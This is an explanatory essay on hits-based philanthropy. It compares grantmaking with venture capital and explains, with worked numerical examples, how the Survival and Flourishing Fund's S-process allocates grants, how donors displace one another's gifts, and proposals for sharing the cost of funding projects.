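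The current version also adds a reason to prefer safer grants. Staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets can have real downsides. Suppose a grant has an estimated 1% chance of producing 1,000 units of value. If the true chance is 0.2%, its expected value is 2 units instead of 10. The same 0.8-point error would barely change the expected value of a grant with a 90% chance of producing 10 units. Coefficient Giving requires clear goals, asks staff to forecast each grant's chance of success, and tracks the forecasts. It also lets experienced staff approve some grants quickly without seeking agreement.

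The page lists three of the foundation's successes. The foundation funded David Baker's protein-design laboratory from 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. It was the first major funder of the movement to loosen American rules on building homes. It also paid for campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Its disappointments include work on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and campaigns for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the public money they sought.

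None of these successes came from spreading money across many tiny grants. Coefficient Giving made several large grants to Baker's laboratory and increased its support for housing reform when the early activists proved effective. By early 2017 the campaigns for hens had received $7.2 million, about an eighth of all the money the foundation had granted outside GiveWell's recommended charities.

### Where the comparison with venture capital breaks down

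Venture investors eventually learn what their investments were worth, but it can take a long time. AngelList calculates that a portfolio with an equal stake in every fund on its platform would have reached a total value of $2.08 per dollar invested by the end of 2025, with only 19 cents of that returned in cash. The rest was an estimate of what the remaining companies were worth. Grantmakers wait as long and often never learn what their grants achieved. They may know that a law passed, but not whether it would have passed without their grant.

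Investors also own part of any company that succeeds, and their share of one large success pays for the failures and for the next fund. A foundation whose grant leads to a cheap vaccine gets no money back, so its budget stays fixed whether or not its earlier grants worked. But the foundation cares about the vaccine's full value to everyone, including value that no company could turn into profit, so it can find a project worthwhile that no investor would fund.

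An investor can lose only the amount invested. A comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out that a grant can do harm well beyond its cost, for example by paying for a dangerous experiment or a campaign that turns the public against a good cause. If 5% of a funder's grants are worth 20 units each, 90% achieve nothing and 5% do 10 units of harm each, the average grant is worth 0.5 units, compared with 1 unit if none did harm. Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible case of each grant for this reason, but venture capital records don't show how often such cases occur.

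Owning shares also gives investors some control, since they often sit on the board and can replace the managers. Open Philanthropy preferred to give to strong leaders with few or no conditions. Ewens and colleagues found that investors who made many small first bets also gave up board seats, so this difference matters less than it once did. The price of a second investment is a more important difference. When a company succeeds, its shares become more expensive, but a laboratory whose pilot succeeds does not charge more for the next experiment. The case for giving much more to early successes is therefore stronger in philanthropy, unless the success also attracts other funders who would have paid for the work anyway.

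Success also brings investors better opportunities. One reader of Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* suggests that a famous venture firm can do well with little research, because the best founders come to it. If so, a firm's record partly reflects its reputation, and a foundation that copied the firm's methods would not get the same results. A foundation with a good name and a large budget may attract strong applicants too, but applicants can often accept money from several funders, so they have less reason to choose between them.

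*High-risk high-reward philanthropy* uses Horsley Bridge's data to argue for spreading donations over many risky ideas. The best funds, which returned more than five times their investors' money, lost money on more deals than funds that returned two to three times. Their big winners returned about 70 times the cost, compared with 20 times for average funds. But funds sorted by their results will have the biggest winners at the top whether they found them by skill or luck, so these figures cannot show whether a fund that looked for big winners would have found them.

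Even if charitable projects are as unequal as start-ups, the best number of grants also depends on how well a funder can identify the hits in advance. Suppose 100 projects apply to a funder with $10 million. Five are hits, and the rest are worth nothing. The value of a hit is the square root of its grant in millions of dollars. If the funder cannot tell the projects apart, it does best to give each one $100,000, which produces 1.6 units of value. If it can pick out a group of ten that contains four of the hits, it should give those ten about 99% of the money, or nearly $1 million each, which produces 4.0 units.

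The venture evidence suggests that professional investors are closer to the first funder when they compare companies they have already chosen. Grantmakers may be better or worse at such comparisons. Coefficient Giving says that past performance is one of the most consistent predictors it has found, which is a reason to concentrate on people with strong records. But the studies of peer review found that scores are a poor guide to the differences among good proposals.

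Hits also have to be large enough to make up for the misses. If a hit does ten times as much good per dollar as the best proven charity, one dollar in ten must go to a hit just to match that charity. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* cites a comparison by Rethink Priorities of seven vaccine research programmes with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Four of the programmes looked considerably less cost-effective than the nets, and the worst, for a widespread Ebola vaccine, was 40 times less cost-effective. The smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines were only about twice as cost-effective as the nets if 60% of people were vaccinated, though fully eradicating smallpox was up to 30 times as cost-effective. A funder with an excellent safe option needs more frequent or larger hits to justify risky grants than a funder without one, however skewed the returns on those grants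 are.

### Counting the hits

Hurford proposed to settle the matter by taking the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, estimating the value of their greatest successes, and dividing it by everything they had spent. This would avoid the weakness of Karnofsky's examples, because the total would include the money spent on failed grants. Hurford offered $1,500 to anyone who did the work, and raised the offer to $2,000 in March 2017 after estimating that it would take about 70 hours.

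By then the plan had changed. A volunteer would rank the twenty largest funders of foreign aid from those most reliant on proven methods to those most willing to gamble, and choose five from each end. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would select two that seemed likely to have had a high impact and two that seemed average. Hurford and a colleague would then judge all 40 without knowing who had funded them. The blinding is a good idea, but picking promising grants would hide the failures the original plan was meant to include. Choosing at random would not solve the problem with so few grants, because if one grant in twenty is a hit, twenty random grants have a 36% chance of including none.

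In August 2017 Hurford reported that the project was not feasible as planned. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed usually started after 2000. No full count of this kind seems to have appeared since.

A foundation could count its hits more easily than it could estimate their average value, because one success on the scale of the Green Revolution would outweigh all the others. Coefficient Giving has forecasts from the time of each grant, so it could compare them with the outcomes, including those of unsuccessful grants. If the true hit rate were 5%, a sample of 200 grants would typically give an estimate between about 2% and 8%. The foundation's published account describes individual successes and disappointments but gives neither a hit rate nor the total value of its grants.

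## A fund that asks its advisers for marginal values

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its advisers how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do at every level of funding, which is the information required to apply the equal-marginal-return rule. Software turns their answers into grants. The fund supports work on AI risk and other long-term dangers to humanity. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who is still one of its main donors. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations but leaves the final decisions to donors. In 2025 about $29 million of its $34.3 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

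### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve advisers, called "recommenders", drew a curve for each application showing the value of another dollar at each grant size. They revised the curves as they discussed the applicants. Tallinn drew similar curves for the advisers, showing the value of letting each one allocate another dollar, and could adjust the final amounts.

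Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has advised the fund four times, published an account of the 2021 round. For each applicant, an adviser set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. The software then simulated the advisers taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar was worth most on that adviser's curves. Advisers could also save money for later rounds by giving it to an entry called "hold". He reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the core process has stayed the same since.

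A donor who sets up a foundation leaves the details to its staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* explains that in the S-process, advisers describe what they would do with every possible budget and then compete to convince the donor. The donor keeps more control but has to judge the advisers.

### Two advisers and three applicants

Suppose Mira and Tom advise a donor on three applicants. The table shows the value, in arbitrary units, that each adviser puts on each successive $10,000 given to an applicant.

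| Applicant | Mira's values | Tom's values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 |
| C | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |

The donor gives each adviser $40,000 to direct. The advisers take turns giving $10,000, with Mira first. For three turns Mira gives to A, where she values the successive grants at 13, 11 and 9, and Tom gives to B. On the fourth turn, Mira values another $10,000 at 7 for A and 8 for C, so she gives it to C. Tom would also have valued C's first $10,000 at 8, but Mira has already given that, and he values the next $10,000 at only 6. He gives to B instead, where he values it at 7. A ends up with $30,000, B with $40,000 and C with $10,000.

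If the donor trusts Mira more and gives her $60,000 and Tom $20,000, the grants become $40,000 for A and $20,000 each for B and C. C's grant doubles although neither adviser has changed their mind about it.

### Why one enthusiastic adviser is enough

After three turns C has nothing, although it is the only applicant that both advisers like. If the software averaged their curves, it would split the first $60,000 equally among all three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the design deliberately favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over those that every adviser is excited about. Advocates of hits-based giving distrust compromise for similar reasons.

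In 2025 the fund ran a main panel of six advisers and two panels of three, one focused on AI's effects on freedom and the other on its effects on fairness. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received about $1 million from the freedom panel and $12,000 from the main one. The fund also created a simulated adviser whose curves averaged everyone else's, which moves the process some way back towards consensus. The simulated adviser directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the money, including $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to the research group FAR AI.

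Tallinn's view of the advisers also mattered a great deal. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness panels to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the three freedom advisers directed $14 million and the three fairness advisers $1.8 million.

Mowshowitz objects that the process hardly distinguishes an adviser who finds a project mediocre from one who thinks it is dangerous. Even if Tom thought A did as much harm as Mira thought it did good, A would still get its $30,000 unless he talked her out of it. Mowshowitz suggests letting advisers enter negative values that the others can see. In 2021 the advisers could keep a grant they opposed off the public list, but they agreed unanimously to give up this veto, since anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant.

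### How large the grants are

The fund sets no standard grant size, so the amounts depend on the curves and the budget. The table is calculated from the fund's lists of recommendations and includes matching pledges, which donors pay only if others give too.

| Round | Grants | Total | Median grant | Largest grant | Share of the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 88 | $34.3 million | $240,000 | $2.0 million | 38% |
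| 2026 | 115 | $63 million | $330,000 | $3.7 million | 35% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The total is higher, partly because Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor. The smallest grant on the fund's 2026 list is $4,000.

Some of the money reaches recipients in smaller amounts through other funds. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the same field, received $675,000 from Tallinn through the S-process. In that month's payout, the fund gave 18 grantees an average of about $55,000 each.

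### What the curves reward

In 2021 the software assumed by default that marginal value falls in a straight line to zero. If an adviser stops funding applicants once the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, an applicant that could use $1 million will get $500,000, while an equally good one that could use only $100,000 will get $50,000. Mowshowitz therefore told applicants to ask for a lot of money and make a credible case that they could spend it. Advisers could change the curve's shape to correct for this, but he thinks they did not correct nearly enough.

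An applicant that gets more than it needs is under pressure to spend it, because unspent money weakens the case for the next grant. Mowshowitz thinks the process also rewarded applicants whose plans fitted a familiar pattern, who knew insiders, and who avoided anything that made advisers uncomfortable. These incentives work against backing unusual projects that one person loves.

Advisers also had trouble expressing their views. Mowshowitz thinks they should have rated some applicants ten or a hundred times as highly as others, but in practice the numbers amounted to little more than a ranking. Advisers were short of time and relied heavily on what they already thought of each organisation.

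Some of these problems came from having too much money. Mowshowitz recalls that in 2021 none of the advisers would have spent the whole budget if given it, so an applicant mainly had to seem better than nothing. Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that by 2024 applications had more than doubled and were consistently better. In 2026 there were over 200, and he could happily have recommended far more money than the round had. When money is scarce, the ranking of applicants matters more and the amount each could absorb matters less.

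Another 2026 adviser complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that colleagues' curves sometimes misrepresented their views. One experienced adviser's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the adviser changed them after the critic objected. A commenter who may have been that adviser thought the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. The critic also found the software buggy, the suggested 30 hours far too few, and the five months from application deadline to decision too long. Still, the critic guesses that the grants produce more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. The fund replied that advisers had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, though they were asked to skim the rest.

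### Publishing the next grants on the list

The curves also show how the fund would distribute a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates adding $5 million and $15 million to the 2025 budget and gives the results for organisations that would gain a substantial amount.

Fifty of the listed recipients would share an extra $5 million. SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, would get $780,000 of it, more than doubling its grant of $754,000. Manifold for Charity would get $580,000 and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI $360,000, though neither had received a grant in the main round. Others would gain mainly from a larger increase. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 from an extra $5 million and $1.2 million from an extra $15 million.

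A small donor who wants to give where the next dollar does the most good can start from such a list. But the list shows only amounts, so the donor cannot tell whether the advisers think the next dollar to SecureBio is worth almost as much as the last one they gave or only half as much. It also goes out of date as soon as other donors act on it, which is one reason for the fund to ask large donors to report their gifts.

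### When one donor's gift replaces another's

Suppose an organisation needs $1 million and a large foundation will pay whatever is missing. If another donor gives $200,000, the foundation pays only $800,000. The organisation's budget doesn't change, so the effect of the gift is whatever the foundation does with the $200,000 it saved. If the foundation's next grant would do as much good as this one, nothing is lost. But a donor who thinks poorly of the foundation's other grants would consider most of the gift's value lost.

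*SFF is very suboptimal* argues that advisers pay too little attention to this kind of displacement. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, fully funds some AI safety organisations and is often happy for other donors to give instead to good projects that it does not fund.

Displacement gives each donor a reason to let another pay first. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* calls this "donor-chicken" and points out that it delays decisions, leaving organisations waiting to learn whether they can go ahead. Mira and Tom have the same problem with C. If Mira pretends not to care about C, her fourth $10,000 goes to A, and Tom pays for C. The table gives the total value of all the grants according to each adviser's curves.

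| What they report about C | Value to Mira | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 41 | 48 |
| Mira understates its value | 48 | 41 |
| Both understate its value | 40 | 40 |

When both hold back, C gets nothing and both are worse off than if they had been honest. Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for this sort of manoeuvre in 2021 but thought the advisers tried hard not to use them.

Overlapping donors can also produce a more varied portfolio than any one of them would. Mira gives three quarters of her money to one applicant and Tom gives all of his to another, yet together they support three. Tom's giving would look badly concentrated on its own. But the variety depends on the advisers forming their own opinions. If they copy one another's past decisions, as Mowshowitz warns they can, twelve advisers may spread the money little better than two.

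### Ways to share the bill

Mowshowitz proposed paying first for any applicant that most advisers would fund if they controlled the whole budget. With the whole $80,000 to spend, either Mira or Tom would give C $30,000. If the donor paid that first and divided the rest equally, neither adviser could shift the cost of C to the other. But A and B would get only $25,000 each, so the process would be less favourable to applicants backed by only one adviser.

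In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who helped to develop the S-process software, launched a platform that lets many donors use a version of it together. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). For example, a donor with a budget of $10 million might want a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, while a donor with $5 million might want it to receive up to $150,000. They would split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor would pay the other $50,000, so the first would pay about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. Donors can revise their plans when others change theirs, and the round closes only when everyone approves the result.

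Under this rule, Mira and Tom would each pay half of C's first $10,000 and end up with 44.5 units of value. Mira could still get 48 by hiding her interest in C. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who games the system this way would be easy to spot, which would defeat the purpose of gaming it.

Another way to stop donors from waiting is to promise money on the condition that others give too. Tallinn offered $10 million for the platform's first round if other donors put in $10 million, and their tentative contributions came to about $14 million. This works only because some of them promised money without the same condition, since the round could not have started if every donor had waited for the rest.

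The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses matching pledges, in which its donors promise to match outside gifts at a set rate. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations. A pledge does more than an ordinary grant only if it leads outside donors to give more or to give to better projects. The fund's software automatically raises the rating of applicants who accept pledges, whereas Habryka's platform leaves advisers to judge whether a pledge would make a grant more cost-effective.

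Some projects cannot wait for donors to agree. The fund lets trusted individuals approve "speculation grants" between rounds, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Habryka's platform offers a similar option in which early donors can be repaid. If someone gives a project $10,000 early and the next round recommends funding it, the first $10,000 of that funding goes back to the early donor's grant budget. If nobody else wants to fund it, the early donor bears the whole cost.
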